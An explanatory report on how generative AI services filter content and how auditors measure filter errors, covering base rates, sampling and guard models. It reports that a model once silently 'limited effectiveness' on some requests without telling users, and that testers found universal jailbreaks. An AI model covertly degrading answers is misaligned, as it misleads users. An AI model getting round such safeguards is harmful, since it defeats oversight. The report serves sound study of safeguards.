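# Content filtering and inference auditing for generative AI services: methods and error rates

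## How AI services screen and record what their models produce

Companies that offer generative AI, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, screen what people ask for and what the models produce. They do much of this with content filters, which are automated checks, separate from the main model, that can block, reroute or flag a request or an output. The companies also keep records of some requests and outputs, and outsiders sometimes want to check those records or run their own tests. This is called inference auditing, where "inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. Auditors check what a deployed model produced, whether the filters worked, and whether the operator ran the model and filters it said it ran.

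OpenAI and Anthropic screen the models they develop. Microsoft runs its own filters on its Azure cloud, where it hosts OpenAI's models and others for business customers. All three companies use more than one check. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to refuse some requests, runs classifiers around them (programs that sort content into categories, usually by a score), and does detection offline afterwards.

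### One request, from account to archive

A graduate student who asks a chatbot why a culture of respiratory virus keeps dying is doing ordinary laboratory work, but the request is close to something OpenAI restricts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment" as an example of dual-use help, meaning help that is useful for both research and weapons-making.

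How a service responds depends a good deal on the user's account. OpenAI has an access program that gives vetted life-science organizations some dual-use help, but it continues to monitor them and blocks the most dangerous categories. It also estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, further restricts sexual content and gore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model itself to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same prompt can therefore produce different results for different users, which a tester with only one account would not notice.

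Anthropic uses small AI systems called classifiers to detect requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful output from its models. On Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line of models, these classifiers run on every request. They cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An attached protocol might therefore trigger a block even if the user's question is fine. Microsoft's filters covered less in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* at the time, they checked the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. They looked for malicious instructions inside documents only if the customer turned that option on and marked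 where the documents were.

When an input filter flags a prompt, Microsoft rejects it and returns an error. Anthropic more often sends the flagged request to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. Its apps then show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning instead of sending them to another model. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company also compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of images that users upload to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

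If no filter has flagged the question, the main model receives it and answers, partly answers or refuses. The service then has to check the output, which is awkward because chatbots display text while they are still generating it. By default, Microsoft has held text in a buffer until the filter passes it. The forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* quotes the company's explanation after a developer mistook the resulting delay for a fault. Customers can instead run the filter alongside the stream, but a user may then read a passage before the filter flags it.

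OpenAI uses a different method for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. Classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. If the activations indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the stream or ends it. All GPT-5.6 conversations also go through a two-step scan. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high. The fast classifier would flag the student's virus question because of its topic, and only the slower model would assess whether the answer was dangerous.

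Models that work as agents, using software tools on someone's behalf, need checks in more places. Microsoft has added two, both still in preview. One checks what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool sends back.

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so operators also review traffic later. Microsoft runs algorithms that look for recurring signs of abuse and may then pull a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs. By default an AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees may also review it if confidence in the automated review is too low. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before facing suspension. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, cut off frontier biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend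 or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that the whole application does not lose access because of one person's misuse. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards reports to the police.

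How much of an exchange (one request and its response) is kept depends on how it was handled. Microsoft's abuse monitoring stores no prompts or outputs during automated review, but it keeps material for human review in a separate store in the customer's region. Some customers get permission to turn that storage off, and they can confirm that it is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". Other operators keep different things for different lengths of time. An auditor working months later may find the full text or only a record that an exchange took place.

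### Refusals, blocks and things in between

When a user sees "I can't help with that," the main model may have declined, which is a refusal in the strict sense, or the model would have answered but a filter blocked it. The two can look identical to the user.

A model's refusals come mostly from its training, while an operator can adjust or replace a filter without changing the model. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The distinction also affects how to read published scores. OpenAI runs its standard tests for disallowed content with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so those scores measure the model's own behavior, not what a user of the full service would encounter.

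Developers who reach a model through its programming interface (API) get more clues than people using an app, though the clues are not entirely reliable. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates three cases:

- a classifier stops the response, and the API returns the stop reason "refusal";
- the input fails a validation check, and the API returns an error;
- the model itself declines, and the API returns ordinary text.

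But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, contradicts the list by stating that classifier blocks and the model's refusals both arrive as "refusal". The guide may describe where the API was heading, since Anthropic had said in 2025 that it would eventually bring every type under that one signal. Another field is supposed to name the policy area behind a block, such as "cyber" or "bio", but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that it can be empty and that this is normal. Counting "refusal" responses therefore gives a developer only a rough count of filter blocks.

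The app's user may not see the refusal signal. It goes to the app's software as a normal, successful response, and the app's developer decides what to display.

Some answers are neither complete nor refused. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained models to give "safe completions", which answer at a general level and leave out detail that could help someone do harm. A student asking about cell culture might get two sensible paragraphs and never learn that anything was left out. Claude Fable 5 went further at its launch in June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out a passage in Anthropic's system card saying that the model would identify requests related to developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). While the limit was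 hidden, a user who got a poor answer had no good way to tell whether it was deliberately limited or just an ordinary bad response.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 exchanges, 50 contain content that the operator's policy prohibits. The base rate (the share of all traffic that is actually prohibited) is therefore 5%, a figure chosen for convenience.

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
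|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Filter lets it through | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 19 permitted exchanges that the filter flagged are false positives, and the 10 prohibited ones that it let through are false negatives. Three rates follow:

- The false-positive rate is the share of all permitted items that the filter flags: 19 of 950, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of all prohibited items that the filter flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
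- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact prohibited: 40 of 59, or about 68%.

The 19 mistaken flags are 2% of the acceptable outputs, which is the false-positive rate, and 32% of all flags. These two percentages are easy to mix up.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the filter flags exchanges that score above a threshold the operator picks. Suppose the operator raises the threshold, and the filter now flags 30 of the prohibited exchanges and 5 of the permitted ones. Precision rises to 86% and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%, but recall drops to 60%. Microsoft lets customers make a coarse version of this choice by setting the severity level at which filtering begins.

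All of these terms depend on what the policy permits, and users and operators tend to apply them differently. The student's question is harmless, so a block looks like a false positive to the student. If the policy bars unvetted accounts from that kind of help, the operator counts the same block as correct. Anthropic describes its Fable safeguards as intentionally broad and does not recommend those models for professional biology research. A filter like that could have a low false-positive rate by the operator's count and still block many legitimate scientists.

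For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately hard test set that mixes borderline cases from real traffic, known bad conversations and synthetic examples. The table gives only recall, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100%, so the figures don't show how often the system blocks permitted work.

### What an audit can ask, and who can ask it

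An auditor who wants to know what the service produced in the student's exchange needs the text itself or a trustworthy record of it. If a fallback model answered the student, the record should include that answer and ideally the flag that led to it.

Even with a perfect record, someone has to read each flagged exchange and apply the policy to decide whether the flag was right. To find false negatives, they also have to read exchanges that no filter flagged, which is far more work because nearly all of them will be harmless.

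An auditor may also ask whether the stated model and filters ran at all. Anthropic's API identifies the model that answered and, when the developer has set up server-side fallback, lists each attempt. After a fallback, the API may send later turns of the conversation directly to the substitute model for about an hour. Those turns are recorded in the usage data, but the answers carry no handoff marker. Microsoft's 2024 documentation stated that if the filtering system was down or too slow, the request would complete unfiltered, with an error message in the response. In both cases the evidence is the operator's own statement, so a customer who does not trust the operator needs some kind of technical proof.

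How well anyone can answer these questions depends on their access to the service's data. The operator has the most access, since it can combine stored text, filter scores and account histories, but it is also evaluating its own service.

A business customer sees only its own traffic and the signals the API returns, so it may be unable to tell why a filter's ratings have changed. On Microsoft's support forum, jaehyung1.lee, who signed as "lge electronics", reported that the filter had begun rating content as less severe than before. The customer asked whether this was an improvement, a loss of sensitivity or a temporary fault, and requested the history of changes to the filter's configuration that would be needed to find out.

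Researchers without privileged access can send test prompts and study the responses. They know what they asked, which makes errors easier to label, but they do not see the filter's scores or other people's traffic. Large-scale testing also costs money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including some about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and these charges also apply to researchers testing in good faith.

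Contracted evaluators get more information. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI gave four private testing organizations live classifier labels and the written reasoning of its safety reasoner. It gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the same material and the exact policy wording. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. These are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards across many different requests. The results are strong evidence that a skilled attacker can produce false negatives, but they do not show how common false negatives are in ordinary use. Real attackers also would not have had the labels to guide them.

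Regulators can require reports in a set format. Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. The company notes in it that the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. Regulators with inspection powers can also ask for internal documents or direct access. Courts usually become involved last, once there is a dispute, and can order an operator to hand over records that nobody else outside the company could obtain, if the operator still has them.

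## What statistics says about filter errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 exchanges, raising the threshold cut false positives from 19 to 5 but doubled misses from 10 to 20. Lowering it would do the reverse. Recall and the false-positive rate are both 100% when the threshold is so low that the filter flags everything, and both fall to zero when it is so high that the filter flags nothing. The ROC curve joins these two points by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A better classifier has a curve that rises more steeply from zero, while a new threshold only picks a different point on the same curve.

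Operators often set a filter's threshold by capping false positives. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for instance, Anthropic's researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives on ordinary chat under fixed limits.

A threshold that works on one kind of conversation can fail badly on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that adds up risk over a whole conversation. The detector, using a threshold set on one safety dataset, flagged all 120 ordinary chat sessions in a first sample from another source.

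### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an exchange is prohibited, C_FP the loss from blocking a permitted exchange, and C_FN the loss from letting a prohibited one through. Correct decisions have zero loss.

- Blocking is a mistake only if the exchange is permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Letting the exchange through is a mistake only if it is prohibited, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

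Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: block when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the operator should block exchanges that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%, and the operator should block even an exchange that is 98% likely to be harmless. Banks do something similar. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the cost of a mistake depends on the size of the payment. By the same logic, a filter needs a much lower threshold for nerve agents than for insults.

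The rule also explains why an operator might flag more once it has a fallback. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the threshold for flagging is about 0.1%. If the fallback is an answer from a weaker model, and that bothers the user only a fifth as much as a block, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. False positives then become more frequent, though each does less harm.

All of this assumes that p is a real probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Some classifiers rank examples well but estimate probabilities poorly. For these, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) recommends trying many thresholds on labeled data and keeping the one with the lowest total loss from errors.

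A probability that is accurate at one base rate will be inaccurate at another. Elkan proved a formula for converting it when only the base rate changes. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of prohibited and permitted examples might give an exchange a 90% chance of being prohibited, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1 exchange in 100,000 is prohibited, the odds for the same exchange fall to 9 to 99,999. That is a probability of about 0.009%, far below even a 1% threshold.

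### Rare content and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. Its filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the dangerous exchanges and about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 9.5 out of 509.5, or about 2%.

In general, with base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

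*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models' behavior, reports precision in this way, at a base rate chosen to resemble real use. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Dangerous exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
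| False-positive rate cut to 0.005% | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| 1,000 dangerous exchanges instead of 10 | 950 | 500 | 66% |

Perfect recall barely helps, because the filter already catches nearly everything and the false positives remain. For half of all flags to be correct, recall divided by the false-positive rate must equal (1 − π)/π, which is 99,999 here. The example filter's ratio is 1,900. At 95% recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, proves that the ratio requirement applies to any classifier, including human judgment.

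Computer security researchers encountered this problem long ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector catches every trace and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson then grouped the records into events of ten and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 events, which gives about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off." Axelsson assumed the traffic figures, but the same arithmetic applies to any alarm that a person has to answer.

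Whether 2% precision is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. It would be far too low for banning accounts, since about 98% of the bans would be wrong. For automatic blocking, stopping all 510 flagged exchanges is better than letting them all through if a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a wrongful block. A miss could plausibly be that harmful if the exchange contains a bioweapon protocol, but probably not if it contains a rude joke.

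Test sets tend to overstate a filter's precision because they contain a far higher proportion of prohibited material than real traffic does. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. A combination of several detectors ranked above a single detector in the test results, but at a base rate of 1% the combination had 13% precision and the single detector had 57%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

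Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative. In the example, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude keyword filter for toxic comments on news sites. It was right nearly 95% of the time but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term, so a platform with such a filter could report the 95%. Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall.

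### Per exchange or per session

A filter's false-positive rate is higher per session than per exchange, because a working session may have dozens of exchanges. Suppose the rate is 0.05% per exchange and errors are independent. The chance that 40 harmless exchanges all pass without a flag is then 0.9995 to the 40th power, or about 98%, so about 2% of harmless sessions of this length would contain at least one false flag.

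Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025), in *FLAME*, did this calculation for a filter on a medical chat service. A 1% false positive rate per message becomes 4.9% over five messages, and nearly 10% if the filter checks the user's messages as well as the model's. But in production, the share of sessions with a reported false positive was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate. They attribute the smaller increase to real users' messages being mostly safe.

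Clustering of false flags would also produce a gap like that, and there is good reason to expect it. Some users' harmless requests repeatedly resemble prohibited ones. For example, a biologist regularly asks about viruses, and a penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, often pastes in exploit code. A flagged file can also stay in the conversation and trigger the filter again on the next turn. In the experiments described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters' extra false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic.

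An average error rate can hide large differences between types of session. In an invented example, 1 session in 100 is biology work, where the filter wrongly flags 4% of exchanges, and the rate in all other sessions is 0.01%. The overall rate is still 0.05% per exchange. If each session has 40 exchanges, about 80% of biology sessions would contain a false flag, compared with 0.4% of the others. The figure for all sessions is about 1.2%, which is lower than the 2% from the independence formula, and a biologist could not use it to estimate their own risk of a false flag.

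Recall also depends on whether it is measured per exchange or per session. A filter that catches half of all dangerous exchanges would catch at least one exchange in 97% of five-exchange attacks if its misses were independent. But an attacker who has found a working jailbreak will probably get through all five times, so recall per session could be much closer to 50%.

### What the flag rate can and cannot show

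Operators rarely have labels for their production traffic, but they can always count flags. The flag rate is πR + (1 − π)F. In the million-exchange example it is 0.051%, almost the same as the false-positive rate of 0.05%, because nearly all the exchanges are harmless. A developer can therefore use the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to estimate the false-positive rate, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their figure also happens to be 0.05%.

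The approximation fails once prohibited content is about as common as the flags. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were dangerous, the flag rate would be 0.145%, nearly three times the false-positive rate.

The filter's recall can't be estimated from the total number of flags. If the filter caught all 10 dangerous exchanges, it would flag about 510 in total, and if it caught none, about 500. That difference is too small to detect, because chance alone moves the number of false flags by about 22 either way from one batch of a million exchanges to the next. Having someone read every flag would show how many dangerous exchanges the filter caught, but not how many it missed.

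*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge flagged no defects in one set of a service's conversations. The paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true defect rate unless people label some conversations independently.

### Sampling for missed content

To estimate precision, reviewers only need to read a random sample of the flagged exchanges. Recall also depends on the unflagged ones, where misses can be very rare. To estimate the miss rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, reviewers need a sample that contains about 96 misses. If 1 unflagged exchange in 1,000 is a miss, they have to read about 96,000. In the example with 10 dangerous exchanges in a million, the filter misses only one or none, so even reading everything would give a very rough figure for recall. Test prompts are the only practical way to measure recall for content that rare.

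For more common violations, stratified sampling reduces the work. The auditor sorts unflagged exchanges into bands by classifier score, has people read a random sample from each band, and scales each result up to the size of its band. With made-up numbers:

| Score band | Unflagged exchanges | Number read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
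| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |

The filter missed an estimated 680 prohibited exchanges. If it correctly flagged 1,320 others, its recall is 1,320 out of 2,000, or 66%. A simple random sample of 3,000 exchanges would have contained about two misses, too few for a reliable estimate.

The classifier's score is used only to choose which items people review, and people still make the judgment. Wei and colleagues note that a bad score therefore wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate. In their simulation on the news comments, the best version of the method needed about half as much labeling as random sampling. They recommend bands of equal size and a small pilot sample to find which bands need more reading.

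Pinterest has used a related method daily for over a year to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that an item's chance of selection depends on its views and risk score, with a small minimum so that every item can be selected. The estimate weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance, which corrects for oversampling risky items. An AI model labels the items, and Pinterest checks the model's labels against human judgments.

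Both methods need the text of unflagged exchanges, or a sample of it saved at the time. If the operator has deleted the text and kept no sample, an auditor can't use either method to estimate what the filter missed.

### Small samples and zero errors

If a tester sends 50 harmless prompts and the filter blocks 2, the measured false-positive rate is 4%. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, a range wide enough that the filter could be quite good or quite bad.

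Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula on simulated data. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

The usual formula breaks down completely when the tester sees no errors, because the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the filter were perfect. A better bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing in n trials. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives F ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for drug side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. (It is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

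If a filter blocks none of 300 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. To support a claim that the rate is 0.05% or less, the filter would have to block none of about 6,000 harmless prompts.

In the stratified example, readers found no misses among 1,000 exchanges in the low-score band, but by the same bound the true rate there could be as high as 0.3%, or 2,700 misses in 900,000 exchanges. Recall would then be about 28% instead of 66%. Finding no misses in 9,000 exchanges from that band would lower the bound to 300 misses. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) warns of the same problem with a classifier for text describing injuries. The estimated failure rate was 2.2 in 100,000, but a few undiscovered misses, each standing for a large amount of text, could make the true rate much higher.

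These formulas also assume that trials are independent. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested a guard that stops users of web applications from reaching other people's data. The guard wrongly blocked none of 810 harmless requests, which were 27 requests repeated 30 times each. The reported upper limit on the error rate is 0.5%, but Ndebugre says the interval measures the guard's consistency, not how it would perform on new requests. With 27 independent requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 11%. Filter tests that reword the same few prompts have the same problem.

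### Correcting for labeling mistakes

The people who label the samples also make mistakes. If they recognize a share r of prohibited exchanges and wrongly mark a share f of permitted ones, and the true rate is θ, the rate they report is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Readers marked 5% of the exchanges in the band just below the threshold as prohibited. If an expert panel rechecked some of their work and found that the readers recognized 90% of prohibited exchanges and wrongly marked 1% of permitted ones, the corrected rate would be (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.5%. The estimate for that band would fall from 500 misses to about 450.

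When violations are rare, items that labelers wrongly mark matter much more than those they overlook. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content is prohibited and labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items they mark are mistakes. In an audit of unflagged traffic, these mistakes look like filter misses, making the filter's recall seem worse than it is. Pinterest leaves its main figure uncorrected until f, the rate at which labelers wrongly mark allowed content, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

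The panel's estimates of r and f are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and ordinary sampling error. The uncertainty in f alone can be large. If the 1% came from 2 mistakes in 200 permitted exchanges, the Wilson interval for f is 0.3% to 3.6%, so the corrected number of misses could be anywhere from about 165 to 525 even with no other uncertainty.

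The formula also becomes unstable as r approaches f. If labelers are only guessing, r equals f and the formula divides by zero. Low recall makes the estimate nearly as unreliable. The judge in *Catching One in Five* recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of defects. If a judge like that reported a 10% defect rate, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it flagged good conversations.

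Labelers may also make more mistakes on difficult content. The readers in the stratified example can't have a 1% error rate in every band, because that rate would have produced about 10 false marks in 1,000 exchanges in the low-score band, and they made none. Applying one value of f to all three bands would give negative estimates in two of them. Dobi and colleagues deal with this by measuring the labelers' error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample. An auditor using score bands could have the panel recheck some exchanges from each band and correct each band's estimate separately.

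## Filter designs and their benchmark scores

The simplest filters check content against a list, and the most complex are language models that work through a written policy before they answer. The formulas for error rates apply to all of them.

### Hashes and word lists

A hash filter compares the hash of each upload with the hashes of files that people have already identified as prohibited. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records an image's rough pattern of light and dark, which mostly survives resizing and compression. The filter accepts a match if two perceptual hashes differ in only a few bits. Allowing more bits to differ catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated images.

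Neither kind of hash can detect an image that nobody has catalogued, and almost everything an image generator produces is new, so operators also need a classifier. OpenAI asks developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material to its general moderation model, and it offers approved organizations a separate image classifier for such material.

A word list does a similar job for text. The software usually converts a message to a standard form, for example by removing capitals and accents, and then looks for listed words or patterns. This is fast, and anyone can see why the filter flagged a message. But a word list can't tell a threat from a news report about one, and it misses the same idea expressed in different words. The keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built for news comments missed two thirds of the toxic ones.

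### Classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text and images for developers. Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the original text classifier in 2022. Its successor, omni-moderation, dates from September 2024 and is based on the language model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*.

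OpenAI's moderation endpoint gives each message a developer submits 13 scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the endpoint, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The model flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Developers can ignore the flags and set their own thresholds on the scores, but OpenAI warns that those thresholds may need recalibrating whenever it upgrades the model.

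Seven of the 13 categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer submits an image by itself, these categories always score 0, so someone who hadn't read the guide could easily mistake an unchecked image for a clean one. The endpoint can also flag a good answer, such as a refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, measured on public text samples. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the fraction of test items that belong to the category. The reported scores range from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. They date from September 2024 and don't measure how often the default thresholds flag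 harmless text.

A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from its training data, for example that any mention of an ethnic group is a sign of hate. For an earlier version of its classifier, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled them hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

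### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that someone has trained or instructed to classify requests or outputs against a content policy. It typically works like this:

1. The operator's software puts the conversation into a template, along with a list of harm categories and a question about whether the latest message violates any of them.
2. The guard computes a probability for each possible next word, as any language model does.
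3. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the code of a category.

The probability of "unsafe", divided by the combined probability of the two words, can serve as a score, so an operator can set a threshold here too. Four families appear in most comparisons:

| Guard | Developer | What it labels | Versions in 2026 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Safe or unsafe, with a harm category | Llama Guard 3 (text), Llama Guard 4 (text and images) |
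| ShieldGemma | Google | Violations of a few harm policies | ShieldGemma (text), ShieldGemma 2 (images) |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals | The original 7-billion-parameter model |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Gen (whole messages), Stream (token by token) |

A guard tends to miss harms that its training didn't cover. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on about 1,200 items, half of them harmful, from six safety datasets. All four had false-positive rates below 33%, the average for six general-purpose language models, although those models were small and fairly old. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, one of the six datasets.

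### Models that read a policy at run time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer gives the model a written policy and the content to classify. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, which the developer can read, and then labels the content. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy instead of collecting new examples and retraining a classifier.

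OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right on 46.3% of items in an internal test. The test supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label was right, so a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would score only 48% if its errors were independent. The internal safety reasoner OpenAI uses on its own services scored 52.2% on the same test.

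On two public datasets, the gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores of 79% to 83%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the earlier example of 1,000 exchanges, precision was 68% and recall was 80%, which gives an F1 of 73%. F1 leaves out harmless items that the filter correctly passed, so it isn't a substitute for a false-positive rate.

OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can beat a model that reasons from a policy. Reasoning is also slow and expensive, which is one reason OpenAI runs faster classifiers before its own safety reasoner.

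A model given a policy can still apply the notion of harm it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting from the policy the rule that a piece of content breaks, so that the correct answer becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its answer to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow user-defined policies, did so in only 36%. An operator who relaxes a rule should therefore check that the filter has stopped enforcing it.

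### Filters that work during streaming

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores for a streamed response only after the model has finished writing, which may be too late to stop a user from reading it. Qwen3Guard-Stream has extra output layers that classify the text after each token (a word or part of a word), but it is still a second language model. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured total serving costs up to 2.7 times those of the main model alone when a second large model served as the guard.

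The PGuard filter reads the main model's activations and cuts output speed by less than 3%. At each scoring point, often every tenth token, it combines activations from three layers of the model. Two of its three versions also keep a running summary of the earlier text. PGuard then computes probabilities for 29 categories of harm. If any probability crosses its threshold, the application can report the response, stop it or steer it elsewhere.

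Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the responses it missed, and test answers may become harmful sooner than answers in long real conversations. Frequent scoring also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm over one odd phrase. The running summary seems to help with this. When a version with a summary flagged a response, its risk score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 consecutive tokens about 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for versions without one.

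### Image filters before and after generation

An image service can check the prompt and any uploaded pictures before generation, then check the finished image. Blocking a prompt avoids the computation needed to generate the image. But the check on the finished image has better evidence, because an innocent prompt can produce a prohibited image and an alarming prompt can produce a harmless one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the company also checks during generation, using a safety reasoner that evaluates images and Sora 2 videos step by step and can block them before they are complete.

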